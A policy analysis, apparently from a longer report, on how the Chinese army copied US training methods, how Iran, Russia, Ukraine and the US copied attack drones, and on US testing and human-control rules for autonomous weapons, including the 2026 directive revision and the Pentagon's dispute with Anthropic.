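The PLA's habit of publishing its failings could count as a frank review. In testimony to a congressional commission, Dennis Blasko, a retired American military attaché, distinguishes slogans about general weaknesses, such as the "Five Incapables", from criticisms of particular units. He thinks the top leadership approves the slogans. Repeating a slogan that Xi has endorsed takes no courage, so the criticisms of units could be more useful. But Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025),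 a survey of the Chinese military press, found that these articles describe problems the PLA has had for years. Each article explains how the unit "solved" its problem, but none says whether the solution went into guidance for the rest of the army.

This evidence is limited, since Western armies also copy and paste paperwork. An army that complains in public about faked reports may have more of them than other armies, or it may just be more willing to complain.

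### Harder exercises since 2018

US Army analysts now take Chinese training seriously. T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), from the Army's training command, describes Zhurihe as a direct analogue of the National Training Center and one part of a much larger system. Every Chinese service now has training centres with opposing forces. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, expanded its opposing-force unit from a battalion to a regiment in 2018. The air force is moving from scripted scenarios to free air combat against different types of aircraft. The analysts credit new training standards, which the PLA began issuing in 2018, with helping to drive "transformative change".

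In some respects, China's training facilities surpass the American ones they imitate. The mock town at Sanjie, a base in Anhui province, covers 0.8 square kilometres and has buildings of more than six storeys. Its American counterpart at Fort Irwin covers 0.5 square kilometres and uses shipping containers for many of its buildings.

T2COM has better evidence of how much training takes place than of whether it is judged honestly. Satellite images can show a tall building but not whether an umpire let a brigade win an exercise there because a general favoured it. The analysts admit that Chinese media mention the new standards only in passing. As an American training command, T2COM also has some interest in portraying its opponent as formidable, though nothing suggests that it fabricated its account.

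A better sign is that visiting units kept losing. NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the American military's National Defense University, noted that Chinese army units still "routinely come in second" in their own exercises, five years after the blue force's debut. If the old deference had returned, the visitors would have started to win. The losses could also mean that the units weren't learning much, but they show that somebody was still recording defeats.

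Training across the services is less advanced. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #22* (2026) reports that in May 2026 PLA Daily promoted new measures in the Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea, that favour joint performance in realistic combat over individual honours. This suggests that units were not already training that way. Drawing on a similar article from January 2026, Army War College's *The PLA's Joint Operations Training Reform Remains in an Exploratory Phase* concludes that the PLA has not finished reforming joint training that it considers potentially problematic.

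### Why the flight deck was easier to copy

A navy finds out quickly if its crews don't follow deck procedures, because a misplaced fuel hose or a failure to wave off a bad approach can kill people in front of witnesses. Poor procedures can persist while a ship flies little, but not once it launches dozens of aircraft a day. Pilots also have a strong reason to insist that deck crews follow the rules. "We must entrust our lives to them," a J-15 pilot says of the deck crew in *Meet the men who give nation's aircraft carriers a cutting edge* (Zhao, 2025).

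Rigging a military exercise causes no immediate deaths. The visiting brigade gets a good report, which pleases its general, and the report's errors stay hidden until a war. China has not fought one since its border conflicts with Vietnam. The soldiers in a future war would benefit from an honest result, but they have no say in how the umpires score the exercise. A trial of a new weapon, including one that relies on AI, would have the same problem if the officers running it answered to the weapon's sponsors.

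The PLA therefore copied the American deck procedures in a form that works, using them with Soviet hardware and adding some hard lessons learned at home. Its copy of the opposing force, at Zhurihe, also works, since it has repeatedly beaten units whose commanders badly wanted to win. Frank review has spread less well, and units whose year-end reports repeat the previous year's problems have adopted it in form only.

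## Attack drones copied among Iran, Russia, Ukraine and the United States

Engineers who copy an enemy's drone usually start with a wreck, whereas Chinese sailors learned American deck procedures from films, manuals and a few official visits. The engineers can learn a lot from a wreck quickly, because a cheap attack drone depends on far less tacit knowledge than a jet engine does. Since 2022 Russia has bought an Iranian drone and the means to build it, the United States has copied the same drone without permission, and Russia and Ukraine have imitated each other's smaller drones throughout their war. Iran has also copied the United States. It captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011 and later displayed aircraft of the same shape.

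### The Shahed-136 in Russia

The Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone, which flies into its target and explodes. It has triangular wings, a small piston engine and a propeller at the back. The crew enters the target's coordinates before launch, and the drone steers there using satellite navigation and sensors that track its movement. *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, a satellite-imagery study by the think tank CSIS, gives a reported range of more than 2,000 km and a warhead of up to 90 kg.

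The first Iranian Shahed drones reached Russia by August 2022. By early 2023 Iran and Russia had agreed that Russia would also make them, at the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, under the name Geran-2. Seltzer and Caves (2024), in *Alabuga Drone Plant*, compare the early arrangement to a franchise. Iran shipped disassembled drones for Russian workers to put together. The plant would then make the airframes while Iran supplied components and advice, and would eventually make as much of the drone as it could itself. In March 2023 the plant reportedly sent employees and students to Iran for training.

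Satellite images confirm that the site grew from two unfinished buildings in 2021 to as many as 116, but they can't show how many drones it makes. The usual estimate of more than 5,500 drones a month comes from Ukrainian intelligence, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

Prices are even less certain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024) puts the whole deal at $1.75 billion. WikIran (2024), a site that publishes leaked Iranian documents, breaks this down into about $1.15 billion for 6,000 drones and the rest for help with the factory, shipping and other services. DroneXL's trade-press article *Iran's drone blueprint gave Russia a mass-production weapon* (2026) gives a far lower price per drone.

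| Drone | Price each | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136, Iran's opening offer | $375,000 | Leaked contract, WikIran |
| Shahed-136, agreed price for 6,000 | $193,000 | Leaked contract, WikIran |
| Average Russian cost, 2022 | $200,000 | Ukrainian intelligence, Egypt Independent |
| Average Russian cost, 2025 | About $70,000 | Ukrainian intelligence, Egypt Independent |
| Geran-2 | About $20,000 | Trade press, DroneXL |
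| LUCAS, the American copy | About $35,000 | US military spokesman |

The higher figures include Iran's profit, and the lowest may be an estimate of parts and labour. Even the highest is far below the price of a cruise missile, so a buyer can tolerate many failures.

Engineers in Russia did try to improve on Iran's dated manufacturing methods and achieve better quality control, according to leaked factory documents that the Washington Post obtained and the Press Herald reprinted. Better quality control helps a drone reach its target, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can call the drone back.

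A person chooses the target of a basic Shahed-136 but cannot control the drone after launch. TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities* describes the lack of long-range control as a major limitation of the Shaheds that Russia uses in large numbers. Iran may have had a more controllable version. The encyclopedia entry *HESA Shahed 136* cites a British report to the UN Security Council about attacks on moving ships in 2023, which would have required a homing sensor, an operator watching a live feed, or both. Investigators found a satellite-phone SIM card in the debris.

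Russia has since fitted some Gerans with cameras, radio links and mobile-phone modems, which let an operator steer the drones deep inside Ukraine. It did this to hit moving targets, and by December 2025 Ukrainian reports described operators using the cameras to attack mobile air-defence crews. The same link would let an operator abort an attack, but Russia installed it for purely offensive reasons.

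### LUCAS, the American copy

American engineers first took recovered Shaheds apart to learn how to shoot them down. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Uses Shahed-Class Strike Drone in First Combat Deployment* says that this work produced the FLM-136, a practice target made by the Arizona company SpektreWorks. SpektreWorks then offered an armed version, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), which has roughly half the Shahed's range.

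Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth showed LUCAS to the public in July 2025. In December, CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, announced the first squadron in *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). On 28 February 2026, the United States fired LUCAS drones at Iran in the opening attacks of Operation Epic Fury, its part of a joint campaign with Israel. In a post that day, quoted in TWZ's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026), CENTCOM itself described the drones as "modeled after Iran's Shahed drones".

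Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* that the U.S. Army now wants to use LUCAS against warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe. Iran may have recovered a copy of its own design. In October 2026 its army said it had shot down a LUCAS over Bandar Abbas, and state media published a photograph of the wreckage and mentioned an earlier one in July. The United States had not confirmed the loss, DeCamp (2026) notes in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*.

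If the wreckage is real, its communications equipment would interest Iranian engineers most. Photographs from November 2025 show two kinds of LUCAS. One looks like a plain Shahed for fixed targets. The other has a camera in its nose and a satellite terminal on its back, so a distant operator can watch and redirect it. According to OSMP, the drones can also pass messages to one another, which would let a few with satellite terminals connect the rest to an operator. Kyiv Post's *US Deploys LUCAS Drone That Looks Like Copy of Iran's Shahed-136* reported that Washington has not disclosed which satellite service the drones use. DroneXL's *LUCAS Drone's Starlink Terminal Alarms Russian Military Analysts* (2026) describes how Russians are also studying the satellite link.

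The United States therefore added a means of control that most Shaheds lacked, and like Russia it did so to hit moving targets. Newdick (2026) reports in *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* that American policy also requires an operator "in or on the loop" for potentially deadly actions. An operator "in" the loop approves each attack, while one "on" the loop watches and can intervene. Navy weapons specialists checked that the warship USS Santa Barbara could safely store, move and handle LUCAS before the ship launched one in December 2025. That check protected the ship's crew, as the Soviet mine's safety mechanism protected the soldiers who loaded it.

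Much less is public about tests of where the drones go and what they hit. The years of flying the practice target must have helped. But Altman and Rogoway (2026) reported in *Shahed-136 Clone Found By Florida Fisherman* that a fisherman hauled a Shahed-type drone out of the sea off Florida in September 2026, and that Eglin Air Force Base admitted losing one. Losing a drone in a trial is fairly normal, and the incident does not show whether the drone had a device to stop it straying or whether that device failed.

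The next version of LUCAS will rely more on software. Shield AI, an American company, is fitting it with Hivemind, a program that lets a group of drones coordinate, avoid air defences and change route. The company planned to start flight tests in July 2026 and to have one operator direct a swarm in a demonstration that autumn. Newdick reports that the operator will keep authority over strikes and can override the swarm at any time. But an operator can't override drones once jamming cuts the link, and the article says the software will make it easier for them to continue a mission when that happens.

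Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told Newdick that a human always makes the moral decision to use lethal force and the AI then helps carry it out, as with a cruise missile after launch. By that standard, even the basic Shahed has a human in the loop, because a person entered the coordinates. The term "human in the loop" is of little use without specifying when the person decides and how long they have to change their mind.

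### Copying across the front line in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's drones faster than the United States copied Iran's. Thousands of drones crash or land nearly intact, so each army can study the other's radios, processors and explosives. Both countries also post videos of successful attacks, which show how a drone approached and sometimes what its pilot saw on screen. These videos are a biased sample, because an attack that the pilot called off when a civilian car appeared makes poor publicity. A rival therefore learns much more about how to hit targets than about when to call off an attack.

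Ukrainian manufacturers probably copied the fibre-optic drone from Russia, which had it first. Pilots usually control small attack drones by radio, but this kind is controlled through a thin glass cable that unrolls behind it, so jamming doesn't affect it. In March 2024 a Ukrainian radio specialist published pictures of a captured Russian one. Russian units used them in large numbers in the Kursk region later that year, and by the end of the year Ukrainian manufacturers were demonstrating their own.

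The copy kept full human control because the pilot steers the drone through the cable. The pilot can confirm the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. The cable's length also limits where the drone can go. Neither side chose the cable for these reasons, and it adds weight and can snag on trees.

Machine-vision guidance for the final approach reduces this control. The pilot flies by video until the target is in view, marks it on the screen and hands over to the software. The software tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it, usually for the last few hundred metres. If the radio link fails during the approach, the drone carries on. A person still chooses the target but may be unable to cancel the attack. More advanced software searches for targets itself, so the operator no longer confirms them either.

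These two kinds are difficult to tell apart from the outside. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the Russian Lancet drone as reportedly capable of autonomous targeting. Published videos of Lancet attacks show a box around the target, but the box would look the same whether the software found the vehicle or a pilot marked it. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a captured Russian drone, the V2U, which carried an American Nvidia processor and, it said, could find and select targets on its own. The processor is physical evidence, but the claim about the software is an intelligence assessment.

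Ukraine has pursued the same technology, with help from foreign suppliers. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had made significant progress in partial autonomy but still only aspired to full autonomy, and that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. Tseng, who sells Shield AI's AI pilots, said the company had shipped hundreds of them to Ukraine for one-way attack drones and that the drones' hit rate had risen from one in ten to ten in ten, but he gave no trial data.

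The two armies could easily have developed machine vision independently, as they reached the idea at about the same time with the same components. Both can buy the same civilian processors and download the same image-tracking software. CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal from the West Point military academy, emphasises how much both sides' equipment relies on commercial parts, including thousands of drones from the Chinese company DJI.

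DJI's software kept those commercial drones out of restricted areas, such as those around airports. Programmers on both sides circulated modified software that removed these geographic limits, because a soldier can't use a drone that won't take off near the front. They could have replaced DJI's boundaries with military ones, such as a line that a drone may not cross towards its own troops. Some units may have done so, but there is little public evidence of it.

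Russia also copied how Ukraine organises its drone forces. Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. The Russian defence ministry set up a specialist drone centre, Rubikon, that same year and formed its own drone branch in 2025. Rubikon's crews hunt Ukrainian drone pilots, train other units and analyse combat results. The analysis is a kind of evaluation, but it concerns what destroys the most. A Ukrainian scheme has a similar emphasis. It awards units points for videos of confirmed hits, and units can spend the points on new drones.

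Testing before fielding is much more limited. Newdick reports that Shield AI needed only eight weeks to put its software into one Ukrainian attack drone. This speed is reasonable for a country under invasion, and combat quickly exposes a drone that doesn't fly. Combat is less likely to expose software that occasionally picks the wrong target, because the drone destroys itself and perhaps the only recording. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that such software can fail abruptly in conditions its training didn't cover. Their example is a system trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Shield AI is applying what it learned in Ukraine to a drone that the United States has so far used around the Persian Gulf, so good results in one place should not replace testing in the other.

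### Why jamming favours less human control

A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with a stronger one on the same frequency. Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of distance, so a jammer beside the target gains an advantage as the drone approaches. If the drone is 10 km from its pilot and 500 m from a jammer of equal power, the jammer is 20 times closer and its signal arrives about 400 times stronger. Low hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds, when a person would make the final check.

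An army whose drones keep missing for this reason will want software that can finish the attack. Jamming then works less well for its enemy, which must keep doing it because many older drones still depend on radio. The enemy also sees how effective the new drones are and wants some. Both governments can end up with less human control without either deciding that it is unimportant. Newdick calls the American requirement for an operator a tactical hindrance that can slow a swarm and make it more vulnerable, and expects the argument to get more heated as adversaries ignore such limits.

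Jamming gives an army a reason to automate the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight, but not necessarily to let software choose the target. Engineers can sometimes defeat jamming and keep the pilot by using a fibre-optic cable. But no cable will reach a target 1,000 km away, and a satellite terminal adds cost, can be jammed, and may depend on a private company's permission. The pressure to automate is therefore greatest for long-range drones, which also fly over the most civilians.

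Armies also have selfish reasons to keep an operator. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks and trucks, and software that recognises a T-72 can't easily identify which side it belongs to. A pilot may know from the radio that a friendly column is on that road. Pilots also avoid wasting drones on decoys and vehicles that are already destroyed, though this matters less as drones get cheaper. Tseng put the price of one Ukrainian attack drone at $8,000, including about $1,000 for the AI pilot, and a commander might accept wasting a few of those on burnt-out trucks. Preventing friendly fire is a stronger reason to keep an operator, because it matters just as much when drones are cheap.

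Governments that want to use threats and pauses in negotiations also have good reason to pay for an abort link, which lets them call off a drone in flight. In March 2025 President Putin agreed to pause attacks on Ukrainian energy sites. Russia's defence ministry said that seven of its drones were already flying towards such targets, and that its own air defences and a fighter had to shoot them down. The ministry had an obvious interest in telling this story, and Ukraine accused Russia of continuing the attacks that night. But the account is consistent with how a basic Geran works, since shooting one down is the only way to stop it in flight.

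### Rules for exported drones

Before the war in Ukraine, the United States tried to attach rules to the drones it sold. *Proliferated Drones*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an export policy of February 2015 that made buyers agree to "principles of proper use". According to the official fact sheet, reprinted in CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017), buyers had to follow international law and, where appropriate, train operators to reduce the risk of unintended harm, so a buyer that took the rules seriously acquired a safeguard along with the aircraft.

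In October 2016 the United States tried to make similar principles international with a joint declaration on how states should export and use armed drones. *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reproduces the full text, which is less than a page long. The signatories recognised that international law applies to armed drones and agreed that exports should be responsible, follow existing control regimes and take account of the buyer's record. They also supported voluntary openness about sales and promised to continue discussions. The declaration does not mention testing, an operator's approval or the ability to call off an attack.

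By August 2017, the declaration had 53 signatories, including the United States and Ukraine but not Iran or Russia. Jensen's *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (2016) and VOA's *US, 40 Other Countries Set Rules for Armed Drones* report that China, Israel, France and the United Arab Emirates also did not join. UNIDIR thought Brazil, India and Pakistan were unlikely to join. Some governments saw the declaration as a text negotiated in advance by a few countries friendly to the United States.

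Rachel Stohl, an arms-trade analyst, said in Defense News' *White House Rolls Out Armed Drone Declaration* that the declaration's standards were lower than those in American law and policy, which could leave American companies facing stricter rules than their competitors. Rights and Security International's *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative* objected to its weak and vague principles. Lin-Greenberg (2016), in *New Declaration on UAV Exports Unlikely to Reduce Drone Proliferation*, argued that a buyer who disliked the conditions could go to China or Israel, as Jordan reportedly had after American refusals. Jordan signed the declaration anyway, which suggests that signing imposed little burden. Later talks on more detailed standards seem to have faded without producing any.

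The United States has since loosened its own drone export rules. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review them much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, explains that this gets around a voluntary missile-control agreement, under which members should normally refuse to export drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. An American official said the aim was to avoid ceding the market to Turkey and China. The Washington Institute noted at the time that it was unclear whether the change would come with any principles on who could receive which drones.

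None of these rules was likely to affect the Shahed. Iran belonged to neither arrangement, and the drone's warhead weighs less than a fifth of the threshold for the missile agreement's strictest limit. Published accounts of Iran's contract with Russia cover prices, deliveries and training, but mention no conditions on use. LUCAS came with no conditions either, because the Americans started from recovered wreckage.

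### Control links, limits and tests

The control links on the American LUCAS and on Russia's modified Gerans are best classed as independent developments, because most Shaheds had no control link to copy and each country added its own to hit moving targets. Ukraine kept human control when it copied the fibre-optic drone, but only because the drone can't fly without it. Russia and Ukraine both removed the geographic limits built into commercial drones. Russia and Iran did not sign the 2016 declaration on armed drones, though it didn't require signatories to test a drone or keep a human operator.

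Machine-vision guidance is harder to classify because it isn't clear who copied whom. In systems where a pilot marks the target, Russia and Ukraine have both kept human confirmation but given up a reliable way to abort the attack. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U, Russia has begun to give up human confirmation as well. There is no good evidence that either country has copied the other's testing before fielding, and neither publishes enough to show how much testing it does.

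## The testing and human-control rules of the United States

The United States has published its main rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, so the Chinese and Russian militaries can read them without espionage. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November of that year, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) says the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy, but criticises much of its content.

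### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on, with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that homes in on a tank its pilot marked on a screen is therefore semi-autonomous. Russia's V2U would be autonomous if Ukrainian intelligence is right that it finds its own targets.

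A "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case where the limit is unclear. A swarm is launched at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

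For both kinds of weapon, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where a force uses the weapon.

The testing rules require testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to look for behaviour that nobody designed. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. When programmers change the software after the initial operational tests, testers have to check that critical safety features still work. Testers also have to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct faults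 discovered in service.

Directive 3000.09 requires only "sufficient confidence" in the weapon and a risk of unintended attacks at "acceptable levels". It sets no numerical threshold for passing, unlike the 1996 mine protocol, which limits how many mines may fail.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check the tests or test plans, the legal review, the risk to anyone who isn't a target, and whether the design allows for human judgment. An approved weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. This should catch software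 that works in a forest but fails in a desert, as long as someone recognises that the change is substantial.

The directive exempts many weapons from the senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and non-lethal ones that act on equipment without physical force, such as jammers. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects rather than people. The directive doesn't apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so it probably doesn't cover the fibre-optic drones that Russia and Ukraine fly. Human Rights Watch points out that it also doesn't bind the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

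In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review. Breaking Defense explains that a waiver can cover the review before development, the one before fielding, or both. It does not formally cover the testing rules, which are in a separate part of the directive. But senior officials use the fielding review to confirm that the tests were good enough, so a weapon that skips that review could enter service without anyone at that level having checked its tests.

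### Whether a human must be in the loop

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning that a person approves each attack, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text doesn't include it either.

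Suppose a commander sends an approved autonomous drone to search a valley for missile launchers for one hour. She has used her judgment about the place, the time, the type of target and the chance that civilians are nearby. The drone may then find a launcher and destroy it without further approval from her.

Pentagon officials add to the confusion by overstating the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one who said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Newdick, writing about the LUCAS drone, also goes further than the text by saying that American policy requires an operator "in or on the loop". Both may describe current practice fairly well. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, though the Pentagon hasn't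 directly denied fielding one. But the Pentagon could change that practice without rewriting the directive, and a foreign government that relied on American officials' statements would think the rule stricter than it is.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to complete it, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and required annual reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

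The update was still pending in July, and no new text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. But a revision could exist without the public knowing. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it, the Congressional Research Service notes, but the secretary need not tell anyone else. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

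Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes draft legislation that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would write the senior review into law and set a stricter standard than the directive by requiring that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. Weapons would have to record how they select targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

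Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it does not apply to software that only suggests targets or drafts a plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version of the bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change".

The war with Iran shows why this gap matters. According to NOTUS, Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labelled as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date. A person who approves a strike can catch an error like that only with enough time to check the records against another source.

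### Principles and testers

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the directive reprints them. Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and methods. "Reliable" means the system has well-defined uses and is tested throughout its life. "Governable" means people can switch it off if it starts doing something they didn't intend.

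The principles fit on a page and any defence ministry could adopt them quickly, but they protect people only after somebody turns them into tests. To test whether a drone is "governable", for example, a tester might measure how quickly an operator can stop it while an enemy jams the radio link. The directive assigns this work to the under secretary for research and the Pentagon's chief AI office. The Pentagon issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and a guidebook for the earlier, developmental stage in February 2025.

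Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services still run the trials, but the office approves the test plans for major programs, assesses the results, and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. A major weapon can't go into full production until the office has reported. An independent office like this is much harder to copy than a set of principles. It also protects testers from the kind of career pressure that decided the results of the PLA's old exercises.

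In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He argued that much of its work duplicated what others did and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. A year later, Liang reports, the Pentagon proposed in its budget request to cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee wanted to put the office in charge of checking that autonomous weapons work.

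An office with half the staff has to look at fewer programmes or look at each one less closely, and the number of programmes is growing. This doesn't prove that American weapons are now tested less well, because the services can run good trials themselves. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new four-star command for drones and robots to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones it lists cover guidance to the force, career fields, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said at a hearing that policy had to grow with spending on autonomous weapons and that "this is where we probably lag behind", according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*.

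### The January strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy called for an "AI-first" fighting force. He judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. He treated slow testing and certification, along with rules on contracts and data, as obstacles to remove. He also wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products.

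Anthropic, which already supplied Claude to the Pentagon, insisted on assurances that the military would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not rule out such weapons forever. He argued that current models weren't reliable enough to choose targets without a person involved, which is essentially a point about testing. The Pentagon replied that the law already limited what it could do and that a contractor should not add limits of its own.

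On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. The government issued the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

The rulings so far conflict. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain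 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The courts decided these cases on the company's speech and its influence over its products, so they did not settle whether such models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

Trump's June memorandum turned the government's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Pakistan had a similar worry about American nuclear locks. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

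### Speed against oversight

Trump argues in the memorandum that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors pressed ahead with AI weapons with little regard for human oversight. On this view, American troops should have the best available tools, and those tools should work in a war whatever the supplier thinks of it. Responsibility should rest with commanders, who answer to elected leaders. If Congress wants to forbid a use, it can pass a law, but a company shouldn't decide this through a contract.

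The memorandum still requires systems to be reliable and controllable, gives officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and calls for a new AI test range if Congress funds it. Michael Horowitz, who developed the idea of adoption capacity, oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive. He told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the coming update because he trusted the military to want weapons that work, but he thought Congress should require human judgment by law.

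Critics think that haste will produce weapons that fail. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the dangers, including friendly fire. He also suggested that an accident could lead another country to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy who knew this could try to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an accident.

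Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI can fail in unfamiliar conditions. They add that engineers who keep tuning a system for one theatre can make it perform worse even in environments it was trained on. They argue that broad principles can't prevent this without specific measures of how a system behaves.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse for lowering safety standards. They point out that American engineers developed numerical limits on risk during an actual nuclear arms race. One of them, Chauncey Starr, proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people. Khlaaf and West think that abandoning such standards could help China, because unreliable systems are easier to exploit.

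The comparison with nuclear power is limited, because a power station isn't supposed to kill anyone and a delay in building one rarely leads to soldiers' deaths. Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a standard for AI because, they argue, AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a fair warning, but a commander choosing between software and a tired analyst still needs to know which makes fewer mistakes. Their stronger point is that someone accountable should decide how much risk is acceptable, and Directive 3000.09 gives no figure for that.

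Other objections have little to do with reliability. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties.

The two sides disagree more about whether the government will pay for testing than about the principle of testing. The Pentagon could deny suppliers any veto and still keep its own testers fully staffed. Trump promises this in his memorandum, but the cuts to the test office make the promise hard to believe.

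### What outsiders can see

The Pentagon publishes its rules, but DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes it as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons.

| Safeguard | Open to a foreign reader | Mostly closed |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Full text, definitions, a flow chart of the review | Any classified guidance |
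| AI principles | Full text | How each weapon measures up |
| Testing guidance | Manuals and guidebooks | Test data, and the conditions in which a system fails |
| Senior review | The criteria and who decides | Which weapons passed, failed or got a waiver |
| Operational test office | Its legal powers, a public annual report | Detailed results for sensitive weapons |
| Accidents | Occasional news, such as the drone off Florida | Internal reports on failures and near misses |

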